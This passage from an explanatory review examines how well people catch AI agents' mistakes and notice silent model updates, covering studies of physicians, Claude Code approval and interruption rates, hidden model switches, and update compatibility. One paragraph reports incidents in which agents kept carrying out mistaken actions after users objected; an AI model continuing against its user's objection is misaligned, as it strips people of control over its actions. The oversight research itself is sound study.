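Pooling the three summaries gives a hit rate of about 52%, a false-alarm rate of about 8% and a d′ of about 1.4. These are rough figures from a dozen people, and for some tasks the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct answer. Each summary came with its own tasks, so we can't tell whether the summaries or the tasks caused the differences in results.

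People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page or make up a missing number. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 12 people used the agent themselves, and one of their tasks was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer.

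### Doctors given wrong advice

Expertise doesn't fully protect people from a plausible mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its citations and could change their minds. The researchers planted no errors, so the model's wrong answers were its own.

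The model's advice raised physicians' average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65%). Physicians kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of the citations seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, since a mistake that is already plausible could also make its citations look more convincing.

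Physicians also turned down good advice, failing to adopt the model's answer in 36% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. They had already committed to an answer of their own, an advantage that someone reviewing an agent's finished work lacks. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed more readily with an AI system's decision when they saw it before forming their own view.

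*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. According to the abstract, this group's average diagnostic reasoning score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice.

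Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases with the flawed advice and 90.5% without it. If the flawed advice did no harm in the three unaltered cases, physicians were right in roughly 62% of the altered ones. This isn't a detection rate, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and some physicians may have been right because they never saw ChatGPT's error.

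*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a study in which 72 physicians received similar advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so using a newer model didn't remove the problem.

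*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of a medical model's responses, and the cardiologists overseeing the model identified hallucinations most of the time. They often described the errors as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. However, the count relies on cardiologists' reports, so it leaves out any hallucination that none of them recognised.

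### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Companies that supply agents can count how often users approve or stop them. In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these requests.

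An approval rate doesn't measure the share of dangerous requests that users catch. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and users approve 9,700 and refuse 300. The approval rate is 97% whether they refused all 10 dangerous requests or approved all 10. Anthropic thinks most requests are for safe, routine commands, so even a very careful user should approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic also ran a test with commands known to be dangerous, and the software vendor Hyrax reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline looks like the approval fatigue described earlier, but we can't tell from the rates alone whether testers stopped reading or became more willing to approve what they read.

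An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. A fair comparison would also count the harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each blocked. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it used the test to support auto mode, in which the classifier takes over most of this vetting. Hightower (2026) reports that auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026.

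Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and click through individual requests by reflex. That may be right, but people can also reject a sound plan because they want something else. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Even if they read the plan carefully, they would miss a fault that arises while the agent carries it out.

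Interruptions are also hard to interpret. The Decoder reports that in another Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, that share passed 40% among people with 750 sessions behind them, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users may have stopped checking every step and started intervening when something looked wrong, much as the railway signallers did. But they may also use the agent for different work than new users do.

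Users may interrupt an agent without having found a fault. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who stepped in to add a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, or who took over before the agent could make a mistake.

A user can also notice a fault and fail to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines a collection of real incidents. In 25 of 42 cases of failed intervention, the agent continued its mistaken actions after the user objected. In 114 of 152 cases where an error went undetected, the finished output looked correct, which suggests that silent defects are common outside the laboratory too. Incident collections include only failures that eventually came to light, so they can't be used to calculate the share of faults that people catch.

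### Wrong answers and unusual behaviour

Most of these studies measure whether people can find a wrong output, not whether they can recognise that a system is departing from its usual behaviour. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so faults were part of its normal behaviour. Participants had used it for only one short practice problem beforehand, so they had little chance to learn what was normal for it.

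In a direct test, researchers would let people use a system until they knew how it usually behaved, then change that behaviour in some sessions but not others. Some of the changes should be harmless, such as doing the same steps in a different order. Researchers would ask people whether the system was behaving as usual, rather than whether its answer was right, and would use the unchanged sessions to measure the false-alarm rate.

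*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that partly answers this question. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

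The radiologists had learned to expect the system to be right every time, and it was then wrong in nearly a third of cases. Many of them evidently kept following its suggestions, but we can't tell from the accuracy of their ratings whether any of them noticed that the system had become less reliable.

People may also compare an agent's behaviour with what they would have done themselves, rather than with its past behaviour. One participant who reviewed Magentic-UI's work said they would double-check if the agent took a different path from the one they would have chosen. This comparison can expose a poor method, but it can't show that the agent's behaviour has changed.

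*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to the question of baselines, because it covers cases where an agent departs from what its user expected. Participants who considered a failure plausible but hadn't experienced it rated it as less noticeable than those who had experienced it did. Experience may teach people what to look for. Or people who missed such a failure may have reported never having had one, which would leave mostly the easily noticed cases in the experienced group.

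Finding errors and noticing changes are connected, because people decide how closely to check a system's work based on what they consider normal for it. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one described checking a system's work closely at first, then handing over the task once it seemed to be doing a good job. If the system later changes and the user doesn't notice, they may keep skipping checks that have become necessary.

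## Can people tell that a model has been replaced?

In the most direct experiment, people did no better than chance. However, they were new to the system, and the researchers switched between two models at random. An engineer who has watched one coding agent for eight months might do better. Nobody appears to have tested this, but experiments on AI explanations suggest that people notice a change more readily if they have learned how the old model behaved.

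### A hidden switch between two models

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) recruited 252 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant did eight searches with a face-recognition system. For each search, they saw a portrait from the American Civil War and a ranked list of similar faces from a database. Participants looked for other photos of the same person, inspected at least three results closely and rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100.

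For each search, the software chose at random between two Microsoft models, one from 2017 and one from 2021. After every search except the first, participants rated the model they had just used against the previous one, on a four-point scale from "very different" to "very similar". The researchers treated each answer as a verdict that the model had changed or stayed the same. Participants made 1,764 of these comparisons and were right in 48.87% of them. That total implies that the model had changed in about 995 comparisons and stayed the same in about 769:

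| | Said "changed" | Said "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Model had changed | 57.0% (hits) | 43.0% (misses) |
| Model was the same | 61.6% (false alarms) | 38.4% (correct rejections) |

The formulas given earlier turn these rates into a sensitivity and a criterion:

d′ = z(0.570) − z(0.616) = 0.18 − 0.30 ≈ −0.12

c = −½(0.18 + 0.30) ≈ −0.24

Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at identifying a change than at recognising that the model was the same. In signal detection terms, participants leaned towards saying "changed" whether or not the model had changed. Someone who always said "changed" would have been right in about 56% of comparisons, more often than the average participant. The slightly negative d′ means that participants said "changed" slightly less often when the model had changed than when it hadn't. If we treat the judgements as independent, chance alone would produce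 a gap this large between the two rates about one time in twenty, so the negative d′ is not a sign of a hidden ability to tell the models apart.

These figures pool all the participants, which can make d′ look smaller than it is for each person. For example, two people who each have a d′ of 1, but have criteria of −1 and 1, have a pooled d′ of about 0.6. Pooling could also hide a few people who were good at the task. But if most participants had been able to tell, they should still have said "changed" more often when the model had changed.

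### Why people missed an obvious difference

The old model returned 378 results on average and the new one returned 20, and the comparison screen showed the number of results for both searches. Differences in this number did not predict people's answers, although anyone who said "changed" whenever it jumped from a few dozen to several hundred, or fell back, would probably have done much better than chance. Differences in waiting time didn't predict answers either, even though the researchers had slowed some searches to 12 seconds, compared with the usual 3 to 5.

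Mohanty and colleagues report instead that people were more likely to say "changed" when their ratings of the model's accuracy in the two searches were further apart. In their methods section, they interpret the same coefficient in the opposite direction, but the interpretation in their findings makes more sense. The comparison screen displayed both ratings, which the researchers acknowledge may have encouraged people to justify their answers after the fact.

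Perceived accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model had changed because it depended heavily on the photo. Each face a participant judged to be a match raised their rating by about 24 points, and each one they judged to be a different person lowered it by about 7. Some portraits had no match in the database, so a person could find a match in one search, find none in the next and conclude that the model had got worse.

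Participants didn't know which model they were using, but across 2,016 searches they rated the new one clearly higher, at 33.6 on average against 18.3 for the old one. Individual ratings varied so much, however, that the two averages were only about 0.27 standard deviations apart (calculated from the reported statistical test). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person who said "changed" whenever their last two ratings were far apart would say it only about one percentage point more often when the model had changed than when it hadn't.

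The engineer has a similar problem. Her agent gets a different task every day, so she may mistake a hard task for a worse model, or an easy one for an upgrade. She might do better to watch something that depends less on the task, such as how many files the agent edits, but she would first have to realise it was worth watching.

People can also adapt to a new model without recognising that it is new. With the new model, participants spent about 17 seconds less on each search, scrolled through about 12 fewer results and found slightly more of the correct matches. When they only believed the model had changed, they scrolled through about two more results and otherwise behaved much as before.

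The experiment differs from a real silent update in two ways, which could affect the result in opposite directions. The model could change with every search, so participants never had time to form a baseline. This probably made the task harder than it would be for an experienced operator. But the researchers also asked them to compare the models after every search, which suggested that a change was possible and may explain why they said "changed" so readily. An operator whose supplier doesn't announce an update has no such prompt and may never consider whether the model has changed.

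### Users who knew about the new model

A second study by Mohanty and colleagues involved people who already knew the old model. Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old photographs, added the new model in April 2023 and let users switch between the two. Ten active users each investigated ten photos and kept a diary for two weeks. The website showed which model was new but not how it differed, so the study tested how users interpreted a change they knew about.

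Seven of the ten users generally preferred the new model. Across 100 photos, users chose the new model for 54, the old model for 27 and both for 19. Some liked having only a short list to check, while others enjoyed searching through hundreds of faces. One user noticed little difference between the models.

Users' theories about the change conflicted. They variously thought the new model focused on eyes and noses, facial hair, or hairstyles. Two thought the old model paid particular attention to headgear. One concluded that the new model could read words written on the photographs. Two felt the old model was slower, although both models took the same time to return results. One of these two cited the old model's longer list, and so may have been judging how long it took to read.

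The researchers did not test these theories against the models, so some may be partly right. But experience with the old model did not lead users to agree on what had changed. A wrong theory can also affect what people check. For example, a user who believes the model reads inscriptions might trust a match too much because the soldier's name is on the photograph.

### A change people were told to expect

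In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) found that people could perceive a change in how an AI model explained its advice. They recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. After excluding inattentive people, they had 361 participants in an experiment on whether mushrooms were poisonous, and 394 and 412 in two experiments on whether borrowers would default on loans.

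Each person made 30 predictions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the model's advice and the two features that contributed most to it, such as a mushroom's cap surface and gill spacing, and could then change their answer. In the first 15 predictions, the researchers repeated three patterns so that people could learn how the model made its predictions. They then told everyone that the model was being updated, gave them a questionnaire and had them wait another ten seconds to make the update seem real.

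After the update, the model highlighted the same two features as before for one group, usually only one of them for another, and almost entirely different features for a third. All three groups received the same advice on each task. At the end, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the updated model used "very different features".

Across all participants, the effect was modest. In the mushroom experiment, people who saw partly or almost entirely different features gave ratings about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those who saw the same features, though the result for almost entirely different features could have been due to chance. The effect was 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in one loan experiment and not reliable in the other.

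People who had learned the old patterns noticed much more. Only 330 of the 1,167 participants correctly answered all three questions about what the old model would predict. In the loan experiment with the clearest result, these participants rated the change 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations higher when the features had changed. The other participants showed no reliable effect, even though the researchers had told them about the update and highlighted the features. This is some of the best evidence that a baseline helps people notice an update. But people who learned the patterns may also have been more attentive in general, so the knowledge itself may not explain the whole difference.

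Noticing the change did not lead people to follow the advice more or less often. That may have been reasonable, since the researchers never told them whether the advice was right. In the loan experiments, however, the change did affect people's trust in the model and their satisfaction with it. Both rose when the model switched from features that seemed irrelevant, such as the month in which a borrower opened their first credit account, to sensible ones such as income, and both fell when it switched the other way. Among people who had learned the old patterns, those who perceived a bigger change also tended to think that the model had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people may assume an update always makes a model better.

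### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Photo searches | Mushrooms and loans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to learn the old model | None, since the model could change with every search | 15 tasks with one model and three repeated patterns |
| Notice of a change | None | An explicit announcement |
| What changed | The number, order and quality of search results | Two highlighted features |
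| Question | How different was this model from the last one? | Does the updated model use very different features? |

People who received the notice knew when to make the comparison and, since it came only once, which tasks to compare. People in the photo experiment had to make a fresh judgement each time. But a notice alone can't explain the difference, because many people who received one still missed the change.

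The cue probably mattered too, because Wang and Yin presented the highlighted features as the reasons for the model's advice. A participant who saw new features therefore had good grounds to think the model worked differently. A long list of search results is more ambiguous, because a common type of face might also produce one. Wang and Yin also chose later tasks that fitted the patterns people had already learned, whereas consecutive photo searches usually showed different people.

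Wang and Yin also asked an easier question than whether the model had been updated. They told all participants about the update and asked only how much the explanations had changed. A person can answer that well and still miss an unannounced update. Even the group whose explanations stayed the same was told about an update, so the experiments cannot show how often people think a model has been updated when it hasn't.

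### Blind tests of language models

Blind comparisons of language models have mostly measured which one people prefer. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, and many users complained that the new model was cold or robotic. Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human evaluations and training data, ran a double-blind test of the two. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on topics such as sensitive life advice and saw unlabelled answers from both models. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the rest were ties.

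Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but if tastes were evenly divided and the conversations were independent, a gap at least this large would still occur about 13% of the time. Preferences also can't show whether people recognised the models, because two evaluators could both know which answer came from GPT-4o and still disagree about which was better.

The evaluators' ratings for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, are more informative. They marked GPT-4o down for it 9% of the time and GPT-5 only 2%, so they did perceive a difference without labels. But they had no such complaint about GPT-4o in 91% of cases, so this trait alone would rarely reveal a switch in a single conversation. The evaluators also saw the two models together, whereas an operator has to compare the new model with a memory of the old one.

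VentureBeat's *this website lets you blind test gpt 5 vs gpt 4o* describes a public website that also asked visitors to choose between unlabelled answers, in this case from GPT-5 and GPT-4o. According to Winsome Marketing, the site's anonymous creator told both models to write short answers without formatting, because it would otherwise have been "too easy" to tell them apart. This is one developer's impression, but it suggests blind tests can remove the cues regular users rely on.

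In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, an annotator reviewing a chat labelled GPT-4o wrote that it "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o". OpenAI had announced that it might send users in sensitive situations to GPT-5, so the annotator may have noticed a real switch. To know how often such suspicions are right, we would need many of them and a record of which model was running in each chat.

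People can also know that a model has changed and still explain the change wrongly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, rejects in its title a natural explanation for the complaints about GPT-4o's successors, that they were less empathetic. The complaints had some basis, since Surge AI's evaluators also found GPT-5 more robotic. Users may have noticed a real change but misidentified it, as some of the Civil War photo enthusiasts did.

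Software can detect differences that people might miss. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *Forty Questions* (2026), researchers used more than 90 questions with one-word answers to identify all ten models they had hidden behind code names.

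An operator often faces a harder problem, because a silent update may replace one version with another from the same developer, and may do so partway through a task. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model continuing another model's conversation imitates the earlier model's style. When a cheaper model from the same company took over, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54%.

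### Experienced operators

Experienced operators may do better than the participants in the photo experiment, because they know the old model and a lasting change gives them many chances to notice it. But the diary study suggests that even regular users can disagree about what a new model does differently. Careless checking or ordinary variation between a language model's answers could also hide a change.

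Researchers could run the direct test outlined earlier with experienced users of a coding agent, replacing the model for some of them on a random date. They should record who reports a change unprompted before asking everyone, since the question itself may make people suspicious. They should also announce an update to some of the users whose model stayed the same. If those users reported as many differences as users with a new model, the announcement alone could explain what people thought they had noticed.

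## What does an update do to what operators have learned?

An operator who doesn't notice an update keeps relying on what they learned from the old model, trusting the system where it used to be right and checking it where it used to be wrong. If the new model makes its mistakes in different places, the operator can miss more errors even when there are fewer to catch. The best demonstration comes from paid online workers playing a simple game, so we can learn more from it about how this happens than about how often it happens at work.

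### Learning where a model goes wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn an AI's error boundary through use. They hired 25 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk for each version of CAJA, a game set on an assembly line. Players decided whether each object was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button that always gave the right one. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

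The game assigned the right answers at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, for example those that were both small and round. If Marvin was right 80% of the time, a player who always accepted its advice or always pressed "compute" would break even. A player who knew the error boundary would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

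On average, players got closer to the best possible score with practice. Bansal and colleagues describe one player whose Marvin was wrong about all small circles. After a costly mistake, she began to override it on small red circles but still accepted its advice on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, then made a mistake on a red one. It took her until about halfway through the game to work out that colour didn't matter.

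The engineer has to learn her agent's weaknesses in much the same way. If it gets a time zone wrong in a booking form, the problem could be time zones, booking forms or only the combination. She will miss errors if her rule for what to check is too narrow, and waste time checking good work if it is too broad.

Players learned simple error boundaries more easily. They earned more when one rule described Marvin's mistakes, such as "red squares", than when two did, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider.

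Less consistent errors also made it harder for players to learn when to trust Marvin. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and right about all the others. Players still improved with practice. In another version, Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the objects that *didn't* fit the rule. Players barely improved, and the share who made the best choice stayed close to 50%, although anyone who knew the rule could have chosen correctly at least 85% of the time.

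These results may overstate people's ability to learn. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, but some of those workers may have played honestly and never found the rule.

An error boundary can also look inconsistent because the operator can't see what separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. An agent might fail only when a file is too long for it to process in full, but the failures would look random to an engineer who doesn't know this limit. A language model's random choice of words adds real inconsistency, so its error boundary may resemble the one that players struggled to learn. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people working with a system.

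### Guessing from a few answers

Nobody can try a language model on every task, so people guess where it will succeed from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 such guesses across 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions. People saw what a model had got right or wrong and judged where else it might succeed. Software could predict their judgements, which suggests that people generalise in consistent ways.

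Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to use them for, especially when mistakes had serious consequences. This may be because people trust an impressive model on more questions. Suppose people trust a weak model on 20 questions and it gets 19 right. With CAJA's payments, they would earn 60 cents. If they trust a stronger model on 60 questions and it gets 48 right, they would earn nothing, because the 12 mistakes would cancel out the gains from the correct answers.

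An update could have a similar effect. If the engineer sees a new model solve a few hard problems, she may stop checking easier-looking work that it still gets wrong. But Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations of different models and did not follow experienced users through an update. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

### A better model and a worse team

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues used CAJA to study what happens when a model improves. Each player judged 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the first 75. They summarised the experiment in a workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019).

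For one group of players, the update was *compatible*, meaning Marvin made no new mistakes. If it had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For another group, the update was *incompatible*, so Marvin was now wrong about some objects it used to judge correctly. For a third group, Marvin became more accurate but kept the same error boundary.

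Players earned more after the compatible update. After the incompatible one, they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust the new version. Their performance fell after the incompatible update and then settled again.

This fall would be less severe with a smaller penalty for mistakes. Here, one wrong acceptance cancelled out four right ones. In the worst case, the new Marvin would make all its mistakes on objects where players had learned to trust it. A player who kept following the old rule would then earn 0.2 cents per object, compared with 3.2 cents before the update.

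Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), written by members of the research team, applies the result to medicine with an invented example. A doctor has learned to rely on a diagnostic model for her older patients. An update raises the model's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces new mistakes on those patients. The example is plausible, but the players in the experiment were not doctors, and the game deliberately left out any expertise that might have helped them recognise a bad answer.

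### Counting the new errors

Bansal and colleagues measure how many new errors an update introduces with a *compatibility score*. It is the share of the cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new model is wrong wherever the old one was right.

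Take 1,000 cases. The old model is right on 800 and the new one on 850, but only 720 of the original 800 stay right. The score is 720/800, or 0.90. Suppose an ideal operator had learned the old error boundary perfectly. She corrected exactly the 200 cases the old model got wrong and accepted the other 800. After the update, she continues to check the same cases:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
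|---|---|---|
| 800 cases she accepts | 720 | 80 errors she lets through |
| 200 cases she checks | 130 checked unnecessarily | 70 errors she corrects |

The update raised the model's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but it lowered the combined accuracy of operator and model from 100% to 92%. Before the update, the operator separated right from wrong answers perfectly. If we count her checks as alarms, her hit rate is now 47% (70 of 150) and her false-alarm rate is 15% (130 of 850), which gives a d′ of about 0.9. She is as careful as before, but she is still using the baseline she learned from the old model.

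The new model's improvements can't make up for this. It fixes 130 of the old errors, but she was already correcting those herself. For an ideal operator who hasn't yet adjusted, only the new errors affect the team's accuracy:

team accuracy after the update = 1 − (old model's accuracy) × (1 − C)

Real operators miss some errors even in the work they check, so they have less to lose from an update. If an operator checks the same 200 cases but finds only half of the errors in them, the update lowers the team's accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. If she finds only a quarter, the update raises it from 85% to about 87%. The update makes no difference if she finds about 38%. In the experiments described earlier, people usually caught between a quarter and two-thirds of an AI system's mistakes, so the same update might help some operators and harm others, especially those who knew the old model best.

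CAJA players could relearn the boundary quickly because they saw the result of every choice. The engineer would find the new errors much more slowly because she has stopped checking the work that contains them. If the agent did 100 tasks a month, she would accept 80, and about 8 of those would be wrong. If she spot-checked one in ten of the tasks she accepts, she would find less than one new error a month on average. She might need to find several before she saw a pattern.

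The compatibility score is an imperfect guide to how disruptive an update will be, because it counts every new error, while an operator is harmed only by errors in cases where she trusted the old model. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a particular user if it introduces no new errors in those cases. They suggest the broader score for systems with many users, because it may be too difficult for a developer to track what each user has learned.

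The score also measures only whether answers are right. If the engineer's agent still completed all its old tasks but began rewriting whole modules, it would score a perfect 1. But her baseline would be out of date, and she might raise false alarms. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, adds that some fields have no agreed right answer to score against. Doctors have no universally accepted test for sepsis, for example.

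### Training a model to avoid new errors

Ordinary training does not ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues studied three prediction tasks: whether a convicted person would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan and whether a hospital patient would die. For each task, they trained one model on 200 examples and then a second on 5,000. They did this with both logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

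| Method | Task | Old model | New model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital deaths | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Hospital deaths | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

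The two model columns give the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who did reoffend, default or die than to one who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every new model was better than the old one, but the new models got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old models had got right.

Such low scores partly reflect weak models. Two models that are each right on 80% of cases must both be right on at least 60% of all cases, so the score cannot be below 0.75. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the score would equal the new model's accuracy. The score of 0.90 in the worked example is only a little better than the 0.85 expected by chance.

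To produce more compatible updates, Bansal and colleagues changed the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. The ordinary loss for one example is

L = −log(p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is 0.11 if p is 90% and 2.3 if p is 10%. It takes no account of what the old model would have said, so training treats a new error like any other. The revised loss adds a penalty, which the researchers call *dissonance*:

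L_c = L + λ_c × D

D equals L if the old model got the example right, and zero otherwise. The developer chooses the weight λ_c ("lambda"). At zero there is no penalty, and at 1 a mistake on an example the old model got right counts twice as much as the same mistake elsewhere.

Making an update more compatible can make it less accurate, because training then puts less weight on fixing the old model's errors. In tests on the three tasks, raising λ_c at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more. Bansal and colleagues also tried penalties that encouraged the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. These worked less well, since the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable. One of them pushed the new model to copy the old one's mistakes as well.

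Which update is best depends partly on how long it will stay in use. Suppose the developer in the worked example could instead release a model that gets 840 cases right, including 784 of the original 800. Its compatibility score would be 0.98, and the ideal operator would let through only 16 errors at first instead of 80. But once she had learned either model's boundary, she would have to correct 160 cases with the more compatible model and 150 with the more accurate one. The more accurate model could be worth the disruption if it stayed in place for years. If the developer replaced it every month, the operator might never finish relearning. Bansal and colleagues note that frequent updates could make it impractical to retrain users each time.

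### New errors in language models

Language models also make new errors when developers upgrade them. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, examined models given extra training for a particular task. After the same extra training procedure, a newer version of the underlying model got some answers wrong that the older version had got right. The researchers' training method reduced these errors by up to 40% in the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two generations of Meta's language models.

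The compatibility score needs more care with language models, because they can fail at a task they usually get right. Suppose an unchanged model always gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets another 200 right half the time and always gets the last 100 wrong. In one run it would answer about 800 correctly. In a second run it would get only about 750 of those right, for a score of 0.94 against itself. If an update then scored 0.90, most of the apparent new errors might not be caused by the update. To separate random errors from those the update caused, a developer could ask both versions each question many times and compare their success rates.

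A dispute from 2023 shows how easily people can mistake one kind of change for another when they test a model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first draft, the share of prime numbers that GPT-4 correctly identified fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that the model had got worse.

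The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Every number in the first test was prime. They tried composite numbers and concluded that the March version had tended to answer "prime" whatever the number, while the June version tended to answer "composite". In signal detection terms, the first test had measured a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, so it couldn't distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a change in criterion. In the coding test, the newer version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running unedited but didn't make the code itself wrong.

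Chen and colleagues later repeated the number test with both primes and composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, but they thought this was partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. That again suggests a change in behaviour more than a loss of ability, since the model might have done better with a different prompt.

This distinction matters when judging how capable a model is, but it may do little to reassure someone who relies on the old behaviour. If the engineer had a script that ran GPT-4's code automatically, the formatting marks would have broken it in June even if the code was correct, so for her these were new errors. Knowing the cause would still have helped her, because she could have removed the marks with a small change to the script instead of looking for a better model.

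### Does "update opacity" add anything?

Hatherley calls the difficulty of finding such causes *update opacity*. It occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why the current version gives one output for an input when an earlier version gave another. He imagines a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and medical history, one before an update and one after, and the system gives them different diagnoses. The doctor can't assume that the later diagnosis is right, because an update can improve a model overall and still make it worse on some cases. The same problem can arise when a doctor works at two hospitals that update their copies of the system separately.

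Hatherley treats update opacity as a type of *inference opacity*, the ordinary difficulty of saying why a model gives a particular output. In principle it adds little to that difficulty, because someone who fully understood why each version gave its answer could work out why the answers differed. Hatherley accepts that models simple enough for people to understand could eliminate both problems.

In practice, most operators can inspect only the current version. Hatherley argues that standard explanation tools cannot reveal what an update has changed, because they show only how the model reasons now. That seems too strong, since Wang and Yin's participants saw explanations from one version at a time, and many who had learned the old model's patterns still noticed when the highlighted features changed. People can compare a new explanation with an old one they remember or have recorded. Hatherley's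 concept is still useful because people need both explanations to see what changed, so even a perfect explanation of the new model may not be enough.

Operators may also manage without knowing why the outputs changed. CAJA players never learned why Marvin made mistakes, only which objects it got wrong, and that was enough to earn a good score. Hatherley cites the experiment as evidence that updates can cause "precipitous" drops in team performance, and argues that update opacity could prolong them. But the experiment varied how Marvin's errors changed, not how well players understood the change, so it does not test whether opacity prolongs the drops. Researchers could test this by telling some players which objects Marvin now gets wrong, and telling others the reason as well. If both groups recovered equally fast, knowing which objects Marvin gets wrong would be enough without the reason.

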